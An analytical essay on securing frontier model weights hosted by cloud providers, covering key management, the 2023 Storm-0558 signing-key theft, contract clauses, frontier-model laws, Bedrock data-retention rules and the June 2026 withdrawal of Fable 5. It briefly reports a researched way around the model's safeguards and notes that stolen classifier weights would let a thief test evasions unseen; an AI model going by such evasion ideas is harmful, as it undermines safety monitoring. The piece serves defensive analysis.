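The current text, in AWS's *Data protection*, drops that word and is clearer about ownership. Each provider has one Model Deployment Account in every AWS region where Bedrock is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and providers can't access them. After a provider delivers a model, Bedrock makes "a deep copy of a model provider's inference and training software" in these accounts. The weights are presumably copied too, since the software can't answer a prompt without them, but AWS doesn't mention them there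 or say who holds the keys.

It's hard to tell whether AWS changed the design or only the description. In the older text, the models appear to stay where the provider uploaded them, while in the newer one, AWS makes its own copy. In programming, a deep copy doesn't depend on the original. If the term means the same thing here, Anthropic could delete the files it delivered, or withdraw permission to read them, without affecting the copies that Bedrock serves. A model that AWS serves from ten regions would presumably have copies in ten accounts, none of which Anthropic can open.

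These accounts are still part of Bedrock. AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* describes the newer serving engine as designed with "Model Deployment Account isolation".

Poolside, which makes AI coding tools, confirms in its documentation that AWS encrypts its models at rest in such an account. For older deployments, Poolside also mentions customer-managed keys for data at rest, where "customer" seems to mean the business that buys from Poolside. That arrangement probably doesn't carry over to Claude, because thousands of companies share the same weights and none of them could sensibly hold the key.

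Bedrock creates further copies when customers tune a foundation model. AWS makes a private copy for each of these customers and encrypts the customised model with its own key unless the customer supplies one. In either case, the key does not belong to the developer. A developer that allows tuning should therefore count the tuned copies too, since they contain most of what makes the original valuable.

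Nothing in AWS's published features would prevent Anthropic from keeping the wrapping key in its own AWS account and giving Bedrock a grant, as ordinary customers do for imported models. This arrangement would be better for developers, and Anthropic would see each use of the key in its own log. The contract between the companies may already provide for this, but neither has published it. The developer should ask which key encrypts the deep copy, because a grant over the delivered files doesn't help if AWS encrypts the copy with its own key.

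### Keys held outside the cloud

AWS, through External Key Store, and Google Cloud, through Cloud External Key Manager, let ordinary tenants keep the wrapping key in a system outside the cloud. Microsoft announced a counterpart for Azure in 2025, though a developer would need to check what it covers now. In each case, the host's key service passes requests to use the key to the outside system, which can refuse them.

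A developer could also build its own key service and have the serving machines contact it directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud account then can't get the keys by editing a policy there. But the developer has to secure a connection over an outside network, protect the keys itself and check attestation documents, which is easy to get wrong.

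Cutting off access to an external key doesn't take the weights back. Suppose a model is running on 500 machines when the developer tells its key system to refuse every request. The machines keep answering prompts because they already have the weights in memory. As they restart for repairs and updates, they fail to load the model, so the service shrinks and eventually stops. Anyone who copied the readable weights before the refusal still has them. Anyone who kept only the data key is nearly as well off, since it can decrypt any stored copy that it encrypted.

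Withholding the key prevents new loads, and it protects stored files and backups as long as nobody has kept the data key. The developer also gets a log that the host can't edit. But if 300 machines load the model on an ordinary day, a dishonest host's request adds only one more entry to that log, and it may look like the others. Requiring attestation for each request helps much more with this problem than moving the key, because a request from altered software should then fail.

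Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that, for particularly risky models, the developer could keep the key service offline and connect it only when a machine needs to load the weights. That could work for a model with a few approved customers on a stable group of machines. On a large public service, machines start all the time, and an outage in the developer's key system would stop the host from replacing failed machines.

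The table sets out the choices. A developer can combine attestation with its own rules or with an external key.

| Arrangement | Who can change the rule | Who sees the log | Offered to ordinary tenants | Documented for model providers on cloud-run services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's key service, host's rules | Host | Host | Yes; AWS's default for imported models | Gap; plausible for Bedrock |
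| Host's key service, developer's rules | Developer's administrators, and the host by bypassing its own service | Developer and host | Yes, on all three clouds | Gap |
| Release only to an attested machine | Whoever can edit the policy or the list of approved software | Depends on whose key service it is | Yes, on all three clouds | Partly: AWS attests the services that handle weights, but hasn't published the key policy |
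| Key outside the cloud | Developer | Developer | Yes, on AWS and Google Cloud; newer on Azure | Gap |

### A stolen signing key

On many systems, a key service identifies the user or program making a request by a token, a short signed message from the login system. The key service checks the signature and then applies its access rule. Anyone who has the login system's signing key can forge a token for another person, including an administrator who is allowed to edit key policies. The signing key is therefore inside the trust boundary around the weights, even though it isn't used to encrypt them.

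Hackers used such a key against Microsoft in 2023. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up to study major hacks. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the board linked to the Chinese government, obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge login tokens. The group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

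Several failures had to coincide for the key to work:

- Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. It rotated keys of this type by hand, stopped doing so in 2021 after the process caused a large outage, and had no alert for keys that had grown too old.
- The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked tokens made it work for business and government accounts too.
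- Microsoft's systems accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued, because they didn't compare them with a record of the ones it had.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. In June 2023 it was alerted to unusual access to its mail by a rule it had written for a log that came only with a more expensive licence. British victims lacked those logs, which made it harder for the UK's cyber security agency to check what Microsoft told it.

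Nobody knows how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when it was created. In September 2023 it said the hackers had probably used an engineer's account to reach a crash dump (a file that records a program's memory when it fails) that contained the key. It later found no crash dump containing the key and told the board so in November, but it didn't correct its public statement until March 2024. The board also couldn't rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

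The board called the intrusion preventable. Microsoft's security culture was, in its judgement, "inadequate and requires an overhaul".

The hackers took email. There is no public evidence that they reached encryption keys in Azure or the weights of any model. The case still shows what a developer should ask a host, because Microsoft could not say when or how the key left its systems. The board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their most powerful keys, and keep the logs for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires. It also wanted customers to receive logs of access to their business data, including access by the cloud company itself, at no extra charge. Such a log would be very useful to a developer with weights on a host's machines.

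The three clouds weren't equally exposed. After earlier attacks on its login systems, Google automated key rotation where it could and began recording many tokens in a database when it issued them, so that it could reject forgeries. AWS had customers' programs sign each request separately, with keys that belonged to one user or role, so a stolen signature would authorise only that request. The companies gave the board these descriptions, which date from 2024 at the latest.

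### What Microsoft changed

By September 2024 Microsoft had moved the signing keys for its consumer login system and for Entra ID, its business login system, into hardware security modules with automatic rotation. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says the company then moved the consumer signing service onto confidential virtual machines and was doing the same for Entra ID. By November 2025, according to Microsoft, about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens used confidential computing. Standard software checked more than 94% of Entra ID tokens inside Microsoft, replacing the mixture of checkers the board had criticised.

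Microsoft has also reduced the number of credentials in one part of its systems that would let a thief into another. By its own figures, this isolation was about 94% complete in April 2025, 98% in November and 98.7% in its July 2026 progress post. This is a real improvement on the weaknesses of 2023, but Microsoft has so many credentials that the remaining 1.3% could still include an important one.

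### The flaw of 2025

In 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to get similar power without stealing a key. *One Token to rule them all* describes how he could have become an administrator of almost any organisation that uses Entra ID. Microsoft's internal services used undocumented tokens, called Actor tokens, to act on behalf of users, and an older Microsoft interface didn't properly check which organisation a token came from. An attacker could have used this flaw to create accounts, give them any permission, and then reach the organisation's Azure resources.

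Mollema reported the flaw the same day, and Microsoft fixed it within days. ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* reports that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0 and that nobody appears to have exploited it. According to SecurityWeek, however, an attacker could have exploited it without leaving a trace, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than usual. Practical 365's *Death by Token* notes that the flaw went undetected throughout the security programme Microsoft started after the 2023 theft.

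A flaw like this makes a careful key policy almost irrelevant for a developer with weights on Azure, because the attacker can sign in as the administrator who is allowed to rewrite the policy. Anthropic operates the Azure-hosted version of Claude, and its administrators there presumably sign in through Entra ID. The same risk applies on any cloud where the host runs the login system that guards the keys. Keeping the key outside the cloud is most effective if the key system's administrators also sign in through a system the host doesn't run, since otherwise a forged login to the host could still reach the key.

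## What the contract and the law give the developer

A host that runs the key service, writes the hypervisor and owns the building can copy the weights if its management decides to, whatever settings the developer has chosen. The developer's protection against the company as a whole is a contract that it can enforce in court. Through the contract and the courts, the developer can make copying expensive for the host and recover some money afterwards, but it can't prevent the copying or undo it.

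### Clauses to ask for

The detailed terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI provide model weights to cloud companies are not public, so outsiders can't tell which of the clauses below they include. A developer negotiating its own contract could ask for all of them.

- Limits on use. The host may load the weights only to answer customers' prompts, and may not study them or use them to improve its own models. This removes the excuse that an experiment was part of running the service.
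- Limits on where copies are kept. A list of regions, buildings and accounts shortens the count of people who could reach the weights. A copy found anywhere else is then a breach in itself, and the developer doesn't have to prove that anybody used it.
- Named staff. The host lists the people or roles with access and asks before adding any. That replaces an "unknown" in the count with a number, though it doesn't bind an executive who is willing to ignore the list.
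- Audit and inspection. The developer, or a firm it trusts, may examine logs, build records and machines. This clause does the most to reveal a breach that the host hasn't admitted. An auditor still sees only a sample, on days the host knows about.
- Notice of breaches. The host must report a suspected theft within hours or days, which gives the developer time to replace keys, stop deliveries and warn governments. The host has to notice first, and in 2023 it was the State Department that discovered the theft of its email from Microsoft.
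- Deletion. The host destroys every copy when the contract ends, including backups and tuned versions, and an officer signs a certificate. Nobody can prove that a file no longer exists, but few people want their name on a false certificate.
- Liability. The host pays an agreed sum, or uncapped damages, if the weights leak through its fault.

Money is a poor remedy for the theft of a model. A payment could cover the training bill and some lost sales, but if the stolen model helps somebody make a weapon, the people harmed get nothing from a contract they never signed. For the most dangerous models, the clauses on location, staff and audit therefore matter more than a large liability figure, because they take effect before anything goes wrong.

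### AWS's terms for a developer that rents machines

A developer that runs its own service on AWS is a tenant, and AWS publishes the terms it offers tenants. A developer spending billions will have negotiated better terms, so the public ones are a starting point.

In its service terms dated 11 May, AWS (2026) promised not to use a customer's content to compete with that customer's products. This is probably the most valuable promise in the document for a developer, because Amazon builds its own models and AWS has used weights as an example of customer content. To enforce it, the developer would have to show that Amazon had used the weights, and the evidence would be inside Amazon.

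The terms also cover operator access. ConductAtlas summarises them as barring staff from customers' content on Nitro machines rented through EC2. This gives tenants a contractual promise they could sue over, in addition to an engineering description. The summarised promise covers those rented machines, not Bedrock, although the summary calls the company "AWS Bedrock" throughout.

On a separate page about privacy, AWS prohibits its staff from accessing customer data remotely, except at the customer's request, to prevent fraud and abuse, or to comply with law. This wording does not cover access by staff who are physically at the machine.

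Other parts of the May terms are less helpful to someone guarding weights:

- Tenants waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers. A developer that wants to inspect the machines needs a separate agreement.
- The duty to supply information runs towards AWS. Tenants must provide material about their content when AWS reasonably asks for it to check that they are complying.
- AWS deletes content after an account closes "in accordance with the technical documentation". There is no mention of a certificate in that clause.
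- Access rules, permissions and usage policies don't count as the customer's content. The list of who may decrypt the weights therefore falls outside the promise not to compete.
- For services still in preview, AWS doesn't warrant that content will be secure, and caps its liability at what the customer paid for that service in the previous 12 months. A developer that had paid $200,000 to try a preview service could recover at most $200,000 for a model that cost hundreds of millions to train. AWS also advises against using previews for sensitive data.

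AWS is much stricter about equipment it owns on a customer's premises. For its Outposts server racks, it allows only people it designates to touch or repair the equipment, forbids tampering and reverse engineering, and warns that the racks may carry tamper monitoring. Customers need AWS's consent to move the smaller Outposts servers. They may not take AWS's portable storage devices out of the country they were sent to, and must return them promptly on request. AWS also withdraws any commitment that depends on physical security at the site, because it does not control the site.

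A developer with weights in an AWS data centre is in roughly the same position as AWS with an Outposts rack in a customer's building, so the developer could ask for the same terms: designated staff, tamper monitoring, consent before a copy moves, and return or destruction on request. AWS would have trouble calling these terms unreasonable in principle, but it could fairly object that they are harder to apply to one customer's files on thousands of shared servers than to a rack in a locked room.

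### Models that AWS sells to others

When AWS runs the service itself, the public terms are between AWS and the people who send prompts. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that classes third-party models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", and buyers accept separate terms for each model. For some developers, those terms include the seller's own licence. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, for example, lists AI21 Labs as the seller of its own models. AWS can change or discontinue any model on Bedrock with notice.

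These terms cover what a buyer may do with the model, but not what AWS owes Anthropic. Even AWS's promise not to compete may not apply to the weights, because Bedrock serves them from accounts that AWS owns. Anthropic isn't the tenant of those accounts, and the bank sending prompts didn't supply the weights. AWS has very probably made Anthropic a similar promise in private, but a developer should make sure its contract explicitly extends the promise to delivered weights.

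The contract should specify which logs the developer can see. An AWS re:Post answer from 2024 quoted documentation under which model providers had no access to Bedrock's logs. This rule keeps customers' prompts from the developer, but it also leaves the developer dependent on AWS to report odd behaviour around its model. A contract could keep prompts private while still giving the developer a log of every time a machine loads the weights.

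The wording also changes often. ConductAtlas recorded revisions in August and September 2026, after the May text. One removed an explicit reference to the data processing addendum that had governed data transfers to Anthropic, but kept the requirement that customers opt in. Both the old and new wording concern customers' data, not weights.

Google's and Microsoft's general cloud terms are structured alike, and most of their promises apply to customer data. Those promises help a developer that rents machines from either company if the contract counts model weights as customer data. For weights delivered to a service that Google or Microsoft runs, equivalents of the seven clauses are missing at both companies.

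### Microsoft holds a licence as well

Microsoft's position with OpenAI's models is different because a contract gives it rights in the weights. The two companies have summarised that contract in two joint statements. Neither company can easily disown these summaries, but they are much shorter than the contract.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) set out its rights in two groups:

1. Rights to models and products run through 2032. They include models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most work), "with appropriate safety guardrails". The statement doesn't define the guardrails.
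2. Rights to research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, run until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, or through 2030, whichever comes first.

OpenAI and Microsoft said that the research category excludes model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and that Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. The Decoder interpreted the statement the same way. Microsoft therefore had rights through 2032 to the weights of the models that OpenAI sells.

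It is less clear whether Microsoft has rights to models that OpenAI keeps for itself. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would not have access to the weights of models "considered 'research'". But the joint statement gives models meant only for internal use as an example of research property, and Microsoft keeps its research rights until AGI or 2030. Read literally, that gives Microsoft rights to the internal models too, for now. Fortune may have had better information than the statement provides, or may have misread an awkward paragraph. Even if Microsoft has these rights, it is unclear whether it holds a copy of any unreleased model.

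When OpenAI later announced new funding and new partners, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement that the October terms still stood. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI may serve its products from any cloud.

The April statement doesn't mention weights, research rights or the expert panel. Because it describes an amendment, and a licence to a model is of little use without the weights, the October position on weights most likely still holds. The research rights are less certain. The amendment adds companies inside the weight boundary without removing any.

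The contrast with a host that may only run the model looks like this, taking the October terms as still in force where April is silent:

| What the company does | Host that may only run the model | Microsoft, with models OpenAI sells |
|---|---|---|
| Loads the weights to answer customers' prompts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tunes the weights for a product of its own | Breach | Probably allowed; its rights cover the weights and the fine-tuning code |
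| Uses the technology to build a rival model | Breach | Allowed, with limits in some cases |
| Passes the weights to another company | Breach | Gap |
| Keeps a copy after the term ends | Breach, if the contract requires deletion | Gap |

As the third row shows, the October statement allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's property to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, limits on computing power would apply to the resulting models. Those limits were set well above what developers were then using to train leading models, so they would have allowed Microsoft to build a model of the size then at the frontier.

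The licence probably allows Microsoft's executives to order engineers to open the weights of a model OpenAI sells, so the more useful questions are how Microsoft protects its copies from everyone else, how many of its teams have one, and what happens in 2033. Neither statement covers deletion. Microsoft could delete the files, but it couldn't remove what they had already contributed to its own models.

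Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, with a stake worth about $135 billion in October 2025. A leak that hurt OpenAI would cost Microsoft a great deal, which gives it a reason to be careful even without a contract.

### What a developer can threaten

A contract deters a host only if the developer could bear the consequences of enforcing it. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1* (2026) filed on 26 October, gives some idea of the balance of power. It describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

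Hindustan Times also reports that, even if the capacity goes unused, Anthropic owes at least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, a total of $269.4 billion. The three clouds also brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic caught one of them mishandling weights, it would naturally want to withdraw the model and leave, but it would lose sales and, unless its contract lets it out after a breach, still owe the money.

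The host would also have a lot to lose. Amazon holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, by Bloomberg's calculation. Reports collected in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion ahead of its listing, which would make that stake worth $135 billion to $180 billion. Cloud companies also keep part of each sale, about 16 cents in the dollar in 2025, according to an estimate in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). This mutual dependence probably protects the weights from Amazon's management better than any damages clause, but it doesn't deter an engineer who steals them for himself, since he doesn't own the stake.

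Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus list theft and conflicts with the cloud companies as separate risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* names hackers, states and company insiders, including people hired under a false identity, as those who might reach Anthropic's models and other intellectual property. The conflicts with the cloud companies are commercial: they can see Anthropic's prices and might favour their own models, and Reuters adds that the conflicts could reduce Anthropic's access to computing power. A prospectus exists to warn investors and commits the company to very little, so I wouldn't read the separation as a finding that the hosts are safe.

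The exhibits to the prospectus are worth checking for contract language, because US rules generally require a company to file the contracts that are material to its business, though it may black out sensitive terms. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year, so it has no prospectus to compare.

### Safety frameworks stop at the company's own models

The hosts' voluntary safety policies mostly don't fill the gaps that the private contracts leave. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, covers frontier models that Amazon develops. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets security levels for Google's own models, with reference to RAND's. Under either policy, a dangerous capability in Claude wouldn't by itself oblige the host to do anything, even though the weights are on its machines.

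Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, calls for stronger protection of weights as a model's risk rises. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security controls to what a model can do and, at the highest capability level, calls for them to be in place during development. It is unclear whether OpenAI requires the same controls of Microsoft, AWS and Google for the copies they hold.

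Anthropic's requirement that partners apply equivalent controls is more useful because it sets out what the developer expects of the host, though it still applies to the host only through a contract.

### Laws on frontier models

Three recent laws on the security of frontier models all put the duty on the developer, which then has to pass it on to the host.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering the host's facilities. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, with no exception for infrastructure that someone else owns. Signatories to the Act's code of practice must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. A developer with weights on Google's servers can't meet that duty without Google's help, which gives the developer a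 good argument for audit rights. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have also signed the code, as developers of their own models.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording covers a cloud host's engineers whether they count as internal or external, so the disagreement between Habryka and Karnofsky on that point doesn't matter here. But the law sets no level of security, so a developer can comply by describing modest measures and carrying them out. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone would not be reportable under that definition.

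New York's legislature went further when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its version counted theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, as an incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, even if no one had been hurt. The governor signed the act that December in return for amendments that moved it closer to California's law.

### Trade secrets and government orders

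Trade-secret law applies directly to the host. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a developer can sue anyone who takes its secret, or who receives it under a duty to limit its use and then exceeds that limit. This is the best legal reason for the clause limiting use. If an executive at the host has the weights studied in breach of that clause, the host is exposed to an order to stop and to damages, which a court can triple if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. Without the clause, the host can argue that it had permission.

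The law protects a secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it, so a developer that handed over weights without confidentiality terms, or never used its audit rights, would weaken its case. A court order also works only on someone the court can find. It would work against Amazon, which has offices, assets and customers in the United States, but not against a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous person who put the files online.

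A government can also demand data from the host without involving the developer. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American cloud companies must hand over data in their possession, custody or control in response to a valid order, even if the servers are abroad. Other countries have their own powers over data centres on their soil, so the list of permitted locations is one of the most practical clauses in the contract. A developer can also ask the host to challenge orders and give notice of them, but a contract can't override a court order forbidding notice.

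Under its May terms, AWS may remove or disable content without prior notice to comply with a government "order or request". It tells the customer promptly afterwards unless the law prohibits that, so the customer might never be told. The clause covers removing content, not copying it. A key held outside the cloud helps against an order to copy the weights only while no machine has them loaded.

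## Keeping control of monitoring, updates and withdrawal

A government can also send an order to the developer, which then needs the host to carry it out. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models, and Anthropic had to ask AWS to take them off Bedrock.

When a cloud provider runs a developer's model as a service, the developer no longer routinely sees prompts and answers, can't change the misuse filters directly, and needs the provider's help to update or stop the service. This loss of control matters even if nobody steals the weights, because a criminal with a stolen customer login can misuse the model through the ordinary service.

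### Who holds each power

| Power | Developer runs the service | Cloud company runs the service |
|---|---|---|
| Read prompts and answers | Developer, within its promises to customers | Host; the developer sees what the host passes on |
| Change the misuse filters | Developer | Host, with new versions from the developer |
| Ban a customer | Developer; the host can also close a cloud account it bills | Host |
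| Update or replace the model | Developer | Host, from files the developer delivers |
| Stop the service | Developer; the host could too, by cutting off the machines | Host, at the developer's request or by its own decision |

Anthropic therefore holds these powers for Claude in Foundry, while AWS holds them for Claude in Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* describes Microsoft as the operator of OpenAI's models on Azure. This is a press account, but it fits what one would expect from Microsoft's licence.

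The power to ban customers gets little attention. AWS reserves the right in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* to suspend customers who break its terms or don't answer its questions. Someone Anthropic has banned from its own API might still be able to open an AWS account, and it's unclear whether the two companies compare lists of banned customers.

### Filters on the host's machines

Safeguards such as filters can determine how widely a company releases a model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 widely because it has strong safeguards, and it gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

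Some of those safeguards come from training. Others are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange as it happens and block it if it seems to involve a dangerous task. A blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A host that ran Fable 5 without its classifiers would be offering a model much closer to Mythos 5.

On Bedrock the classifiers almost certainly run on AWS's machines, since Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that do the inference. Anthropic can train a better classifier, but customers use the old one until AWS installs the replacement. The classifiers also have their own weights, and a thief who copied those weights could test ways of evading the classifiers as often as necessary without anyone seeing the failed attempts.

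Stricter filters also annoy paying customers. Anthropic admitted that the classifier it trained in June flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* advised customers using the model through its service to specify fallback models. A host hears the same complaints and might be tempted to loosen a threshold. There is no public evidence that AWS has done so, or that its contract would allow it.

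AWS has helped strengthen the filters. Its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that AWS's AI red team (staff who attack a system to find its flaws) had worked with Anthropic on Fable's protections.

### Prompts that had to leave AWS

Before June 2026, AWS promised Bedrock customers that it wouldn't store their prompts or the model's answers, or share them with the model's developer. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* stated this policy, and many banks and hospitals chose Bedrock because of this promise.

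Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on 9 June with a different rule. Each model on Bedrock accepts only certain data-retention settings. In mid-June, according to AWS's *Data retention*, these two accepted only "provider_data_share", so customers had to choose it to use them. The setting let AWS keep prompts and answers and pass them to Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS warned in its launch post that a customer's data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

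Earlier Claude models kept their old terms, even within a Fable 5 conversation. If a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered instead, Opus 4.8's terms applied to the answer, and AWS did not share it with Anthropic.

Anthropic defended the retention rule by arguing that some misuse shows only across many requests. An attacker can split a hacking campaign into small tasks that each look harmless, and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that retention let it research jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and conceded that the policy had real downsides with customers. It later added that some misuse comes from people using logins stolen from honest companies, and that checks on single requests would struggle to catch them.

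Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that AWS had thrown away Bedrock's main benefit. Companies paid for a neutral broker between themselves and the developer, and without that, he wrote, Bedrock is "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". He had several complaints:

- Anthropic became a subprocessor, so customers had to revise contracts and privacy records before using the model.
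- AWS wrote that the data left its boundary, while Anthropic's support pages placed it in the customer's AWS environment. Farris thought both could be true, if Anthropic's reviewers read the data where it was stored.
- One API call changed the setting for a whole account, and AWS recorded it under a different event source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing alarms could miss it.
- AWS published a way to forbid the setting across an organisation, but only after launch.

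Regulated customers agreed with him. In InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, a German user calls the rule a deal breaker. Another user asks whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires before a company handles health data. A third commenter replies that Anthropic is keeping the prompts for safety checks, not to train its next model. That is a fair distinction, but a hospital needs the right contract before it can hand over patient data for either purpose.

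Farris overstated one thing. Bedrock had not become Anthropic's own API, because AWS still ran the service and Anthropic's staff still couldn't log in to the machines. The new rule changed who could read the prompts on two models, but not who could reach the weights.

### From Anthropic's reviewers to Amazon's

AWS had dropped the arrangement by the time Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September. Fable 5.1 required a new setting, "aws_review". AWS said that under this setting Amazon personnel do the human review and the data stays inside AWS. By late November, AWS's *Data retention* applied this to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, with data retained for up to 30 days. Anthropic still requires review for access to the models but, according to AWS, receives none of the content.

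The old setting still exists, though AWS calls it "legacy" and writes that sharing with developers is "not supported today". Customers who chose it in June have already permitted sharing, and that permission would still apply if AWS resumed sharing, so they should switch, as AWS suggests.

AWS's documents are slightly unclear about how much traffic Amazon's staff read. One limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, while another allows review of any request. A cautious customer should plan for the broader review.

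This is better for customers who trusted only AWS, but it weakens the monitoring Anthropic wanted. AWS can link suspicious requests across Bedrock accounts, but if an attacker divides the work between Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's API, each company sees only part of it. Anthropic also depends on Amazon to recognise misuse of a model that Amazon didn't train. AWS might pass on warnings with the customer's content removed, but it hasn't published a procedure for this.

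Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy applies on every platform. It covers models whose capabilities Anthropic believes call for extra safeguards, so far all Fable and Mythos models. The policy requires retention for "at least" 30 days, while AWS promises "up to" 30. The difference may only be loose drafting, but a privacy lawyer will want it clarified.

| Models and service | What the company keeps | Who holds and reviews it |
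|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS |
| The same models on Foundry and other services Anthropic runs | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic, by inference from its role as operator |
| The same models on Google's own managed service | All traffic, at least 30 days | Gap |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock, apart from the open gpt-oss family | Traffic a classifier has flagged, up to 30 days | AWS, by automated checks |
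| OpenAI's models on Azure and Google Cloud | Gap | Gap |

The OpenAI row shows that a developer can accept much less control. AWS doesn't share flagged traffic with OpenAI, so OpenAI depends on AWS to spot misuse on Bedrock, as Anthropic now does. AWS also keeps less data to search for misuse.

On Bedrock, AWS offers eligible customers zero retention on these Claude models until 31 December 2026. In October, AWS's *Data retention* said Anthropic chose which customers were eligible, but by late November it told customers to ask AWS. Anthropic can modify or withdraw its exemption, and its real-time classifiers still apply. The search for patterns over time, which was the reason for the policy, is presumably not run for these customers.

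Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the intended replacement, which the company says it designed with more than 100 customers. Activity data would be stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems would search it and send any warnings to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic plans to introduce equivalent controls on all three big clouds, in phases from autumn 2026. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

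Sending misuse warnings to the customer works well when, for example, a thief has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to know. It works less well when the customer is the one misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the suspect. Screening customers for eligibility reduces that risk, but a developer relying on such a scheme should still ask what happens when a customer ignores a serious warning.

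### The withdrawal on 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the government issued an order to Anthropic imposing export controls. It had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which hosted the model, on a way around the model's safeguards. In the report, the model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case produced code to exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The Amazon finding led to the model's removal from every service, including Anthropic's own.

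The evening went like this, in US Eastern time:

- 5:21pm, a Friday: Anthropic received the order. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it decided to cut off everyone.
- 9:01pm: the programmer Willison (2026), in *13th June 2026*, recorded that he could still use Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps.
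- 9:26pm: AWS posted a notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) has a copy with the time.
- 9:59pm: Willison's script, which had been sending the model a greeting about once a minute, got its first error from Anthropic's API.

Anthropic removed access to Claude Fable 5 on its own services, and AWS removed access on Bedrock after Anthropic asked. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* also carried AWS's statement about the request that day. Anthropic's posts are less exact because Anthropic wrote that it was removing access for all users, which implies that it controlled access on every platform. It is unclear who removed access at Google.

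Willison's first error came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. Some of that time presumably went on reading the order and deciding what it required, so the interval overstates how long a shutdown takes. He also tested only one account. AWS's notice came 33 minutes before his access ended, but that doesn't show Bedrock was faster, since a notice can go up before or after the change it describes.

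People who used Anthropic's models through other companies' products found out when those products began failing. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records high error rates on 13 June, as users of the company's coding assistant kept choosing Fable 5. Users could switch to another model manually.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July and promised that the clouds would follow as quickly as possible. Bedrock resumed quickly, and *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, reports a successful reply at 15:50 Tokyo time on 1 July (2:50 a.m. in New York).

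### Ending access doesn't delete the copies

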